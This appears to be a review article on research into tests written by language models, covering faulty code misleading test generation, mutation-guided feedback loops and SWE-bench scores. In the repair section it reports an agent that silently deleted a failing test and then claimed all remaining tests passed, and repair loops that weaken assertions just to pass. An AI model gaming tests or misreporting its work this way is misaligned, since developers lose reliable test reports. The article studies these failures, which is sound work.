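An enforcing test does little harm if somebody soon notices the fault, so Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its enforcing test through each project's later pull requests. They planted the same fault in each later version and reran the test. At the end of the history, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault.

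These rates are weak evidence of how long a real fault would survive. The real projects never contained the planted faults, so no user could report them and no developer could fix them. As long as the mutated line remains, the same test will usually give the same two results. Among the pairs whose fault the researchers could still plant, at least 99.5% kept their status. The experiment does establish that ordinary changes to the surrounding code almost never turn an enforcing test into a useful one.

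The projects' own tests better indicate whether anybody would have noticed the fault. In SciPy, a developer's test failed on the fault in some later version for 36.3% of the pairs, compared with only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. The median period was fairly short, at four to nine months depending on the project.

In a last simulation, the researchers let up to 24 faults build up in one code base. They describe this as a deliberately adverse stress test. When a test enforced one fault, the other faults changed its result in only 55 of 44,974 runs. At the end of the simulation, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults.

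### The same problem without the acceptance rule

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) let models repair only tests that did not compile. Tests that failed on the faulty code stayed in the suite, so any remaining tendency to miss faults must come from how the models originally wrote the tests.

The faults in this experiment are mistakes made by language models. The models wrote ten solutions to each of many short Python tasks from three public collections, which supply a description, a correct solution and tests for each task. The researchers discarded solutions that crashed or failed more than half of the supplied tests. For each task, they kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults are subtle.

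One study compared two ways of working. In one, a model receives the task description, answers with the faulty solution and then writes tests in the same conversation. In the other, it writes tests in a new conversation from the description alone. On average, tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. All five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did worse after seeing the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

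Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the difference. The tests executed about 95% to 99% of the lines in both cases. The researchers also counted how often a suite checked an output that differs between the faulty and correct versions, whatever value the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often did this least, yet they detected the most faults. So the suites written with the code in view often contained the right input with the wrong expected value, as in the Lang-14 example. The researchers didn't examine the expected values directly, but no other explanation seems likely.

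Even at the better figure, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. A plausible reason is that a model that misreads a task when writing the code will often misread it again when writing the tests.

An earlier study from the same research group, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), looked at expected values alone. It gave models a test and a piece of Java code, which was either the original or a mutant, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as correct if it held for the original code, whichever version the model saw.

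All the models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. When the four models in the main experiment saw the whole class and its documentation, their acceptance rate was 7 to 16 percentage points lower for faulty code than for correct code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain a bug did not change the pattern.

This is weaker evidence of fault enforcement than the paper's conclusions suggest. Faulty code made the models less likely to accept correct assertions, but the experiment didn't test whether they would accept the wrong value that the faulty code returns. The incorrect assertions were ones that fail on the original code, and they had no fixed relation to the planted fault. In a second part, the models wrote assertions themselves, but only for correct code.

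### What a description of the intended behaviour changes

If faulty code misleads models, a description of what the code should do might correct them. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying what the prompt contained, using 470 short Python tasks from three collections and eleven models, from small open ones to GPT-4-turbo. The table gives averages over the models and collections. A fault counts as detected if at least one test reveals it.

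| Prompt | Validity rate | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

Adding a description to the faulty code does not change the validity rate, so about half of the tests still contain a mistake. Detection still rises by 21 points because one good test in a suite is enough to detect the fault. A developer using such a suite would catch more faults but also have to sort out many false alarms.

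The 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues found almost no such benefit. When a model already had the faulty code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any of the five models. The choice of faults may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues picked a wrong solution at random for each task, often from a weak model, and a description probably makes a crude error easy to spot. Konstantinou and colleagues kept only the faults that were hardest to expose.

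Leaving out the faulty code raised average detection by 6 points in the first study and 13 in the second. In the second study, three common prompting techniques did not narrow the gap: asking the model to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check its own tests afterwards. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than a full description with the code, with detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher on one of the three collections.

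These results come from small exercises that each come with a full task description. Code in a real project may have only a line or two of documentation, or none. In their 2024 experiment with Java assertions, Konstantinou and colleagues found that adding a method's documentation to faulty code raised the share of correct assertions accepted by the models by 1 to 5 percentage points. The gap between correct and faulty code remained. The researchers also cite earlier work in which documentation by developers improved the accuracy of oracles by up to 20%, compared with about 10% for documentation written by a model.

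Names also give a model information about what a test is for. The name `shouldThrowForExistingPath` includes the expected result, whereas `test0` does not. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and variables with generic ones, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.4 points. Older generators such as EvoSuite produce generic names, which is a disadvantage for tools that use EvoSuite to choose the inputs and a language model to write the assertions.

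#### More context from the faulty code

Bodicoat and colleagues found that models wrote better assertions when they saw the whole faulty class, which at first seems to contradict the preceding results. They took 36 real faults from recent versions of Java projects and removed the assertions from the developers' tests that expose these faults. GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, a model trained on code, then wrote new ones. The models correctly distinguished the faulty version from the corrected one in 40.7% of cases when they saw only the rest of the test. Adding the faulty method left this nearly unchanged at 40.4%, while adding the whole faulty class raised it to 53.6%.

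The improvement came from more assertions compiling. Only 49% compiled when the model was given the test alone, compared with 76% when it was also given the class. Among those that compiled, the share that were correct fell from 83% with the test alone to 68% with the method and 70% with the class. This comparison is rough because the three groups contain different faults, but it fits the finding that faulty code leads models to write wrong expected values.

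Compilation failures also explain much of the difference between prompting methods. Plain requests succeeded in 54.6% of cases, compared with 31.1% for requests that guided the model through reasoning steps. The reasoning prompts often led to extra test code that did not compile.

One of the 36 faults shows why the surrounding code can help even when it is faulty. The class `Safelist`, from a library for processing web pages, holds a list of permitted attributes. Its faulty copy function lets the original and the copy share inner lists, so a change to one also changes the other. But a comment directly above the function describes it as making a deep (fully independent) copy. A model that takes its expected value from the comment will expose the fault.

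These success rates are much higher than a developer could expect, because the researchers supplied inputs they knew would trigger the fault. They also did not test how often the models write failing assertions for correct code.

#### Faults in real Python projects

Huang and colleagues also tried real faults, though without descriptions. They started with about a thousand faults from two collections and kept 41, because for most of the others no model wrote a valid test from either version of the code. In the paper's headline result, which counts a suite only if all its tests are valid, detection fell from 13.5% with correct code to 7.1% with faulty code. The drop is much smaller, from 35.3% to 31.0%, if one valid test that exposes the fault is enough, as in the table above.

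### Tests that follow the original program

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made the same kind of small changes to programs but found the opposite tendency. They took short Java and Python programs from a public collection of solutions to programming exercises and kept those for which a model could write a fully passing test suite. They then altered each program, for example by shortening a loop by one step or swapping a plus for a minus, and asked the model for new tests in a fresh session. In total, eight models wrote tests for 22,374 variants.

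One program reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and counts the distinct ones. An altered version reads only *n* − 1 of the strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected count of 10, but the altered version returns 9.

Of 119,163 tests for programs with changed behaviour, 23,977 failed on the program the model had just read. Over 99% of these passed on the original, which the model had not seen in that session. Haroon and colleagues treat the altered version as the correct one, so they count these tests as errors and attribute them to patterns that the models memorised in training. But the changes closely resemble the mutants in other experiments. If the altered program is the faulty one, about 20% of the tests reveal faults, compared with below 5% in the pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

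The acceptance rule probably accounts for much of this difference. Haroon and colleagues allowed one round of repair, and only for tests that did not compile. Charoosaei and colleagues' procedure would have sent all 23,977 failing tests back for revision. Memorisation may contribute, but the code of SciPy and pandas is public too. The programs were also short, and a reader can often guess the purpose of a short exercise. In the example, a program that asks for *n* texts and ignores the last one looks like a mistake. The models may have inferred the intended behaviour from the rest of the code, without remembering the original.

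Haroon and colleagues ran tests on the original program only if they had failed on the altered one. The other 80% passed, and an unknown number of these may assert the altered behaviour, so we can't conclude that the models rarely enforce faults.

The researchers made a second set of edits that left the behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables or adding an empty `else`, but the average pass rate still fell from 100% to 78.9%. Some drop would be likely without any edit, because they had selected programs whose first suite happened to pass in full. The result is still puzzling, because a test that fails after a harmless edit must also be wrong about the original program, and hardly any of the failing tests for altered behaviour were wrong about the original. Suites that did not run at all may have lowered the averages.

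### Tests written with the correction in view

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for language models. The study used 29 real faults from BugsInPy, a collection of faults in open-source Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of them (69%), while the projects' existing tests detected five (17.2%). Line coverage was similar over a larger set of 52 tasks, at 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human-written ones.

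However, the model had far more information about the faults. For each fault, the researchers built a small store of documents and added to the prompt the three that best matched the function under test. The store held the correction, as a list of changed lines, along with surrounding code and related test files. The prompts also drew on a description of the bug. If the correction was among the three documents, the prompt showed which lines were wrong and what should replace them. The related test files may have included a test that already exposed the fault.

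The human tests, by contrast, were general tests that developers had written before the fault was discovered or without reference to it. A fairer comparison would use the tests that developers add when they fix a bug. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this, presenting the result as evidence that models can write a good regression test when a bug is being fixed. They expect the advantage to disappear when the model knows nothing about the fault. They don't report a detection rate for the 29 faults without the extra context, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much of the 69% depends on that context.

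The number of faults the model missed, nine, may be more useful for comparison with the other experiments. Although the prompts were designed to supply the correction, almost a third of the tests failed to distinguish the two versions.

### Older and newer models on the same faults

None of these studies was designed to measure progress over time, but two of them tested older and newer models on the same faults. In the data from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo differ sharply. The table gives the share of faults detected, averaged over the three collections of exercises.

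| Model | Description only | Description and faulty code | Faulty code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.1% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 88.7% | 87.3% | 49.6% |

Given only the faulty code, GPT-4-turbo was hardly better than GPT-3.5-turbo. Given a description of the intended behaviour as well, it detected nearly as many faults as it did without the faulty code, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo gained nothing from the description. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet resemble GPT-4-turbo in this respect. The improvement therefore seems to lie in using the description, and a better model helps little without one.

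Faulty code lowered GPT-4-turbo's validity rate too, from 79% to 63%. Huang and colleagues found no strong correlation between how well the eleven models wrote code and how easily faulty code misled them.

Konstantinou and colleagues later repeated their 2024 experiment with GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, so their study covers a longer period. The table shows how often each model accepted a correct assertion when given the whole class and its documentation.

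| Model | Correct code | Faulty code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% | 27.1 |

The newest model, GPT-5-mini, gave the right answer most often in both conditions, but its accuracy also fell the most when the code was faulty. This would be expected if newer models are better at working out what code does, because they would more easily detect an assertion that contradicts the code, even when the code is wrong. But the researchers report GPT-5-mini's results only for correct assertions, so a model that had become more likely to accept any assertion would also score higher in both conditions.

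Haroon and colleagues tested more recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each model had its own set of programs. On programs with altered behaviour, GPT-5.2's tests had an average pass rate of 56.2%, compared with 82.9% for the older GPT-5 Mini. Haroon and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the newer model. But if a developer changed the code's behaviour by accident, the lower pass rate could equally mean that GPT-5.2 is more likely to write a test that exposes the mistake.

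## Experiments that feed test results back to the model

The generator that Charoosaei and colleagues studied used a simple form of feedback that rewarded tests only for passing. Researchers have also built feedback loops that reward tests for detecting faults, usually ones planted in the code. If these loops work, developers could get stronger tests from the model they already have.

### How a mutation loop works

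Designs differ in detail, but most follow these steps. The harness, meaning the software around the model, does everything except the writing.

1. The model writes a first set of tests.
2. The harness runs them on the original code and discards those that fail.
3. It runs the remaining tests on a set of mutants and lists the mutants that survive.
4. It shows the model what each surviving mutant changed and asks for tests that kill it.
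5. It checks the new tests in the same way and returns to step 4, until no mutant survives or it reaches a limit.

The Java method below checks whether every bracket in a text has a partner. The method is invented, but the mutant comes from the instructions that *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives to a model that writes mutants.

```java
static boolean isBalanced(String text) {
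    int depth = 0;                        // brackets still open
    for (char c : text.toCharArray()) {
        if (c == '(') depth++;
        if (c == ')') depth--;
        if (depth < 0) return false;      // closed before it was opened
    }
    return depth == 0;                    // mutant: return true;
}

// first tests
assertTrue(isBalanced("(a)"));
assertFalse(isBalanced(")("));
```

The two tests execute every line and take every branch. Both also pass on the mutant, because the first text really is balanced and the second makes the method return before it reaches the changed line. Seeing that line, a model can work out that it needs a text with a bracket left open:

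```java
assertFalse(isBalanced("(a"));
```

This assertion passes on the original and fails on the mutant, so the harness keeps it. Coverage was 100% before and stays at 100%.

### ACH and its predecessors

Chang and colleagues credit MuTAP, first published in 2023, with bringing mutation testing to tests written by language models. MuTAP shows a model the mutants that its tests missed and asks for new tests until none survives. It raised mutation scores and fault detection, but it was tried only on short exercises and students' faulty programs. Meta's TestGen-LLM added tests to existing test classes in real products. It aimed to raise coverage rather than mutation scores, and it kept a new test only if the test built, passed reliably and increased coverage.

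*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes a successor called ACH, which targets faults instead of coverage. An engineer supplies a concern, here past privacy faults. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, then creates a mutant by planting a similar fault in a class. ACH keeps the mutant only if it passes all existing tests, so each mutant it keeps marks a gap in the current suite. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant behaves differently from the original, and prompts it again to write a test that tells the two apart. Engineers see only tests that build, pass repeatedly and catch a fault that no existing test catches.

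In late 2024, Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 Android classes. It produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests, and the model classified 4,660 of these as changing the code's behaviour. ACH generated 571 tests that killed a mutant, about one for every eight of the 4,660. The researchers inspected 381 mutants by hand and found that in 93 of them the model had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that did not exist.

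Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage. They run lines that other tests already covered, but with different data or a stricter check, so a filter based on line coverage would have discarded them. TestGen-LLM's tests killed an estimated 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH, but the comparison favours ACH because it was given the mutants before it generated its tests.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). They considered only about 36% relevant to privacy, but they often accepted the others for covering an awkward special case or untested code. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 and WhatsApp's 50 of 91. Foster and colleagues suspect the gap reflects team culture, but for half of the Messenger tests, the researchers had also removed some candidates before the review. The acceptance rate is good evidence that engineers found the tests worth keeping,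 but nobody has reported whether the tests later caught a real fault.

ACH's fault-writing prompt includes the existing tests. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much this helps, using short Python exercises with a few basic tests and a much larger extended set. They asked models to plant a fault that the basic tests would miss and counted a success if the extended tests caught it. On the HumanEval collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 87.8% of the exercises when it saw the basic tests and in 12.2% when it did not. Only 4.4% of the mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool, met the same standard.

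The model also found gaps in the extended tests. One of the researchers examined 65 mutants that had passed both sets of tests and judged 49 of them to be real faults. Kiele and colleagues did not generate tests from their mutants, so they did not test whether models can fill the gaps they find.

### A critic loop with a fixed starting point

Foster and colleagues did not compare ACH with and without its mutants, so their results can't show how much the mutants improved the tests. Otterson (2026) set out to measure the effect of a feedback loop directly in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, and committed to the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first tests for a Python module. A critic, either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then received the mutants that survived those tests and wrote new tests to kill them, for up to four rounds.

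In the first experiment, the loop with Sonnet 5 as critic killed every mutant that a single request killed, plus 105 more. But each condition started from its own first suite, and first suites vary by chance. On one module, five suites from the same prompt killed between 29 and 45 of 69 mutants.

Otterson therefore ran a second experiment in which all conditions continued from the same frozen suites, five for each of four modules. Sonnet 5 as critic killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the first suite had left alive (95% interval 59% to 94%). Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%.

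The critic's score comes from the mutants in its prompt, so the 78% measures how often a model can write a test for a fault it has been shown. Detecting faults that nobody has pointed out is harder. Chang and colleagues offer some evidence on this with AdverTest, which pairs a model that writes tests with one that keeps writing mutants intended to escape those tests. On real faults from Defects4J, AdverTest detected 8.56% more than the best earlier tool based on a language model. However, the models wrote their tests from correct code, the condition in which Zhao and colleagues also found that mutation scores correlate with fault detection.

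#### Cost and measurement faults

The loop is cheap, at 2.4 cents per additional kill with Sonnet 5 as critic and 0.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra. Sonnet 5 cost more mostly because it wrote almost seven times as much text. GPT-5.6 Terra also killed more of the surviving mutants, by 17.8 percentage points on average. But 39 of the 66 kills that separate the two models come from a single run, in which Sonnet 5 scored zero because one of its answers broke the required format and the next hit the limit on output length.

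The same kind of limit had already produced a false result. Otterson's original analysis of the first experiment found an overwhelming advantage for the OpenAI critic (*p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). But the harness had been cutting off Sonnet 5's answers at 16,000 tokens (word fragments) without reporting it, then rejecting the incomplete files and recording no kills for them. After the correction, the difference came from five mutants and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.0625). Otterson had earlier found a crash that caused every mutant to be recorded as a survivor and an error that stopped new tests from running. Of the $11.05 in recorded costs for the first experiment, only $4.23 went on runs that counted.

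These faults matter for any comparison of older and newer models. If one model writes longer answers, a limit in the harness can look like a difference in test quality.

### Extra attempts and false detections

In Otterson's second experiment, the model received no further requests after writing the suite without a critic. Some of the 78% might therefore have come from asking for more tests rather than from showing the model mutants. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) designed controls for this problem in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation under the Oracle Problem*.

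The experiments used programming-contest problems, for which people have written many correct and faulty solutions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, were given a problem and wrote inputs with expected outputs. On a set of 114 problems, the expected outputs matched those of three accepted solutions only 27.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 50.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, even counting only inputs on which all three solutions agreed. A common way to avoid such errors is to run one accepted solution on each input and use its output as the expected value.

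Liang and colleagues compared three ways of producing tests: one request, one request plus automatic changes to its inputs, and three independent requests. The second and third methods produced the same number of candidate tests. For each method, the researchers selected up to three tests that caught many faulty solutions and scored those tests on other faulty solutions. They then ran the remaining accepted solutions on the selected inputs and removed any test on which the solutions disagreed. The table shows gains in detection over a single request, in percentage points.

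| Problems and model | Changed inputs, before the check | Changed inputs, after the check | Three requests, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 | 18.81 |
| Development set, Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 | 8.25 |
| External set, Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 13.03 |
| External set, Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 8.19 |

Most of the apparent gain from changed inputs was an artefact. If a problem specifies a positive number, for example, an automatic change may make it negative. The accepted solution's output is then arbitrary, and if another program's output differs, the test appears to have caught a fault. Based on the judgments of two doctoral students who reviewed a sample, about 94% of the inputs behind the rejected tests broke the rules of the problem. Asking the model three times worked much better but took three times as many calls.

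The changes to the inputs were automatic, so this comparison provides little evidence about feedback to a model. A second experiment tested such feedback over three rounds. After each round, the researchers told the model which faulty solutions its inputs had caught and which remained uncaught. In a placebo version, the prompts had the same form and showed similar overall progress, but the researchers shuffled which input was listed as catching which solution.

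On the external problems, real feedback scored 0.13 points higher than the placebo with Qwen2.5 and 0.50 points lower with Qwen3.5. Both kinds of feedback scored about 6 points below independent requests with Qwen2.5 and about 3 points above them with Qwen3.5. The multi-round conversation format therefore mattered more than the accuracy of the feedback. In a repeat on 138 other problems, real feedback and placebo differed by 1.99 and 0.28 points, which the researchers class as inconclusive under a rule they had set beforehand.

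This doesn't contradict Otterson's result. Liang and colleagues identified each faulty solution only by a meaningless label, so the feedback told the model that it had missed something but not what. Otterson's critic received the changed line. This information is probably why the loop helps, but confirming that would require giving a second critic the same number of requests without the mutants.

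Kiele and colleagues' retry results also reflect advantages other than feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without the basic tests rose from 12.2% to 83.5% when it had up to three attempts. But after a failure, the harness revealed the basic test that had caught the mutant, including the expected output. It also requested another attempt if the extended tests had missed the mutant. The model's feedback therefore came from the same tests that determined its score.

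### Repair that weakens the assertion

A repair loop, such as the one in Charoosaei and colleagues' generator, revises a failing test until it passes, and often the easiest way to make the test pass is to have it check less.

Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, give an example from ChatAssert, an existing tool that repairs assertions. The test adds a connection to a pool and should then check that this pool holds one connection. The model went through three versions:

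```java
assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"));    // fails: wrong pool
assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0);     // fails: still the wrong pool
assertNotNull(cm);                       // passes
```

The only error in the original test was the name of the pool, and the expected value of 1 was correct. In its first repair, the model removed that value but kept the wrong name. The final assertion checks only that the object managing the connections exists.

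Li and colleagues removed one assertion from each of 500 tests in Java projects and asked models to replace it. ChatAssert raised the share of passing assertions from 55.0% to 68.4% with Qwen3-Coder-30B, and from 61.4% to 73.2% with GPT-5-mini. Using only the tests for which every method had produced a passing assertion, the researchers then compared how many mutants the assertions killed, as a percentage of the number killed by the developer's assertion. Assertions from a single request scored 92.8% and 91.7% with the two models, and ChatAssert's scored 87.5% and 86.3%. An empty check, `assertTrue(true)`, scores about 40% because many mutants crash the test before it reaches the assertion. Measured from that 40% baseline, ChatAssert's assertions scored about a tenth lower than those from a single request.

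Repair may not explain the whole loss, because ChatAssert also uses different prompts. Li and colleagues found that assertions that first passed in later rounds of repair killed fewer mutants, but the tests that need many rounds are probably also the hardest.

An agent that can edit the whole suite can simply delete a failing test instead of repairing it. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair (2026)* describes an agent that failed several times to repair a test, removed it without saying so, and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. The study recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion or to the set of tests.

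### Why a wrong expected value survives

A mutation loop guards against empty assertions, because an assertion that checks nothing rarely kills a mutant. But like a mutation score, it gives no protection against a wrong expected value that comes from the code. Let *P* be the supplied program, *M* a mutant, *x* the test's input and *y* the expected value. The harness keeps the test and credits it with a kill if

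$$P(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad M(x) \neq y.$$

The second condition improves the inputs by pushing the model towards ones on which the mutant and *P* differ. The first condition sets the expected value to whatever *P* returns, so if *P* is wrong for the input *x*, every test the loop accepts for *x* asserts the wrong value.

Suppose the developer's version of `isBalanced` ends with `return true` by mistake. The correct assertion, that "(a" is not balanced, fails on this version, so the harness discards it. A model asked for mutants might change the last line to `return depth == 0`, which repairs the program. The loop would treat the repaired program as a surviving mutant and prompt the model for a test that kills it, such as one asserting that "(a" is balanced.

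Foster, Otterson, Chang, Li and their colleagues all treat the supplied code as correct, so their experiments can't show how often this happens. The assumption suits ACH, which is meant to protect working code from future changes, but it is much riskier for code that a model has just written. Chang and colleagues let AdverTest keep tests that fail an assertion on the original code, because such a failure may reveal a bug, and they exclude these failures from the kill count. But they ran the system only on code without the fault, so they did not test whether such failures reveal bugs.

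### The contributions of the loop and the model

Li and colleagues ran the same methods with three models, so readers can compare the effect of the method with that of the model. Their own method, DCAware, gives the model an outline of the relevant classes and lets it query a debugger for values from the running program before it writes the assertion. It involves no repair. The table shows mutants killed as a percentage of those killed by the developer's assertion, counting failed assertions as zero.

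| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 50.8 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Repair loop (ChatAssert) | 59.0 | 61.6 | 59.6 |
| More context, no repair (DCAware) | 73.2 | 78.2 | 82.2 |

The repair loop adds 6 to 8 points over a single request, because the gain from more working assertions outweighs the loss in their strength. DCAware adds 22 to 29 points. Switching between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini changes the result by at most 4 points for a single request and 9 for DCAware. However, these models differ in size, not generation, so the table is weak evidence of how much newer models help. DCAware's advantage also depends on the program being correct, because DCAware copies values from it as it runs.

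Kiele and colleagues come closer to comparing model generations, though for planting faults rather than writing tests. Without the basic tests in the prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded in 5.5% of the HumanEval exercises and the newer GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 11.6%. With them, the rates were 31.7% and 81.1%. The newer model alone added 6 percentage points, the tests alone added 26, and the two together added 76. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's advantage over GPT-3.5-turbo likewise depended on a description in the prompt.

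On this evidence, the information in the prompt accounts for more of the measured improvement than the choice of model, and newer models make better use of that information. Both comparisons rely on faults planted in code that the researchers assumed was correct. For real faults in code that may be wrong, no experiment has yet separated the effect of a feedback loop from that of a newer model.

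## The rise of SWE-bench scores and what they measure

SWE-bench provides the best-known trend in coding progress to compare with progress in testing. Its top score was 2% in 2023 and 97% in September 2026. However, the two figures come from different task sets and harnesses, and a change that passes isn't always correct.

### The first scores and the Verified subset

When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than the model could read at once, so a keyword search picked files for the prompt. The model then wrote its change in a single answer without running any code. In about 65% of tasks, the search used for the 1.96% result found none of the files that the developers had edited. When the researchers supplied those files, Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks.

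An agent can look for the files itself. According to SWE-bench's website, a harness called SWE-agent scored 12.47% in March 2024. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a December 2024 leaderboard that helps separate the harness's effect from the model's. On Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, Claude 3 Opus solved 4.33% when a search picked its files and 11.67% with SWE-agent.

The task set changed in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. These form SWE-bench Verified, which most later scores are based on. Removing unsolvable tasks raises scores even if the models stay the same, so the earlier results aren't directly comparable with scores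 on Verified. By December 2024, the best agent on the Verified leaderboard had reached 55%.

### Results with a single harness

Scores on Verified still depended on the harness. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. Their research group, Epoch AI, upgraded its harness in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. The default graph in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

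Vals AI, a company that tests models, publishes a better series on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Of its 88 results, 84 use mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command line as its only tool. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved for five of these. The last three columns group the tasks by how long their reviewers estimated an experienced engineer would need, and omit the three tasks estimated at over four hours.

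| Model | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0 | 84 | 65 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4 | 88 | 75 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 90 | 79 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 93 | 88 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

The score rose by 28 points in about a year, from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to the page's date of 1 September 2026. The success rate rose most on the longest tasks, though the last column covers only 42 tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores can't rise much further.

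Small differences between models mean little even in this series. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports an official run that also used mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, close to its result on the Vals AI page, but GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, three points below its result there. Different reasoning settings or harness versions may explain the gap. SWE-bench's developers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. Such differences are much too small to explain a rise of 28 points.

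### Flawed tasks and remembered solutions

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were still flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid, because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the same share of all 85 tasks is invalid, they make up about 6% of the benchmark. The 10% figure assumes that tasks solved by only one or two of the agents are also flawed at that rate.

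In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, partly because of an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other function name fails.

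The other reason was that models had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the task's description and the developers' fix. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in software development and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

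A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of them may be easier than the engineers thought, or the model may have guessed or remembered what the descriptions left out. OpenAI found a case where GPT-5.2 remembered. The tests for one task require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the project had introduced it. Gains above about 84% are therefore weaker evidence of coding ability than gains below it.

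### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public set has 731 tasks, the private set has 276 from startups' unpublished code, and Scale holds back the other 858. The developers' fixes average 107 lines across four files.

Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score on the public set in Scale's table, at 61.5% (plus or minus 3.1 points), followed by GPT-5.4 at 59.1%. Both models ran with mini-SWE-agent. The table omits newer models such as Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a rise from 23.3% to a higher figure, 80.3%, in eight months.

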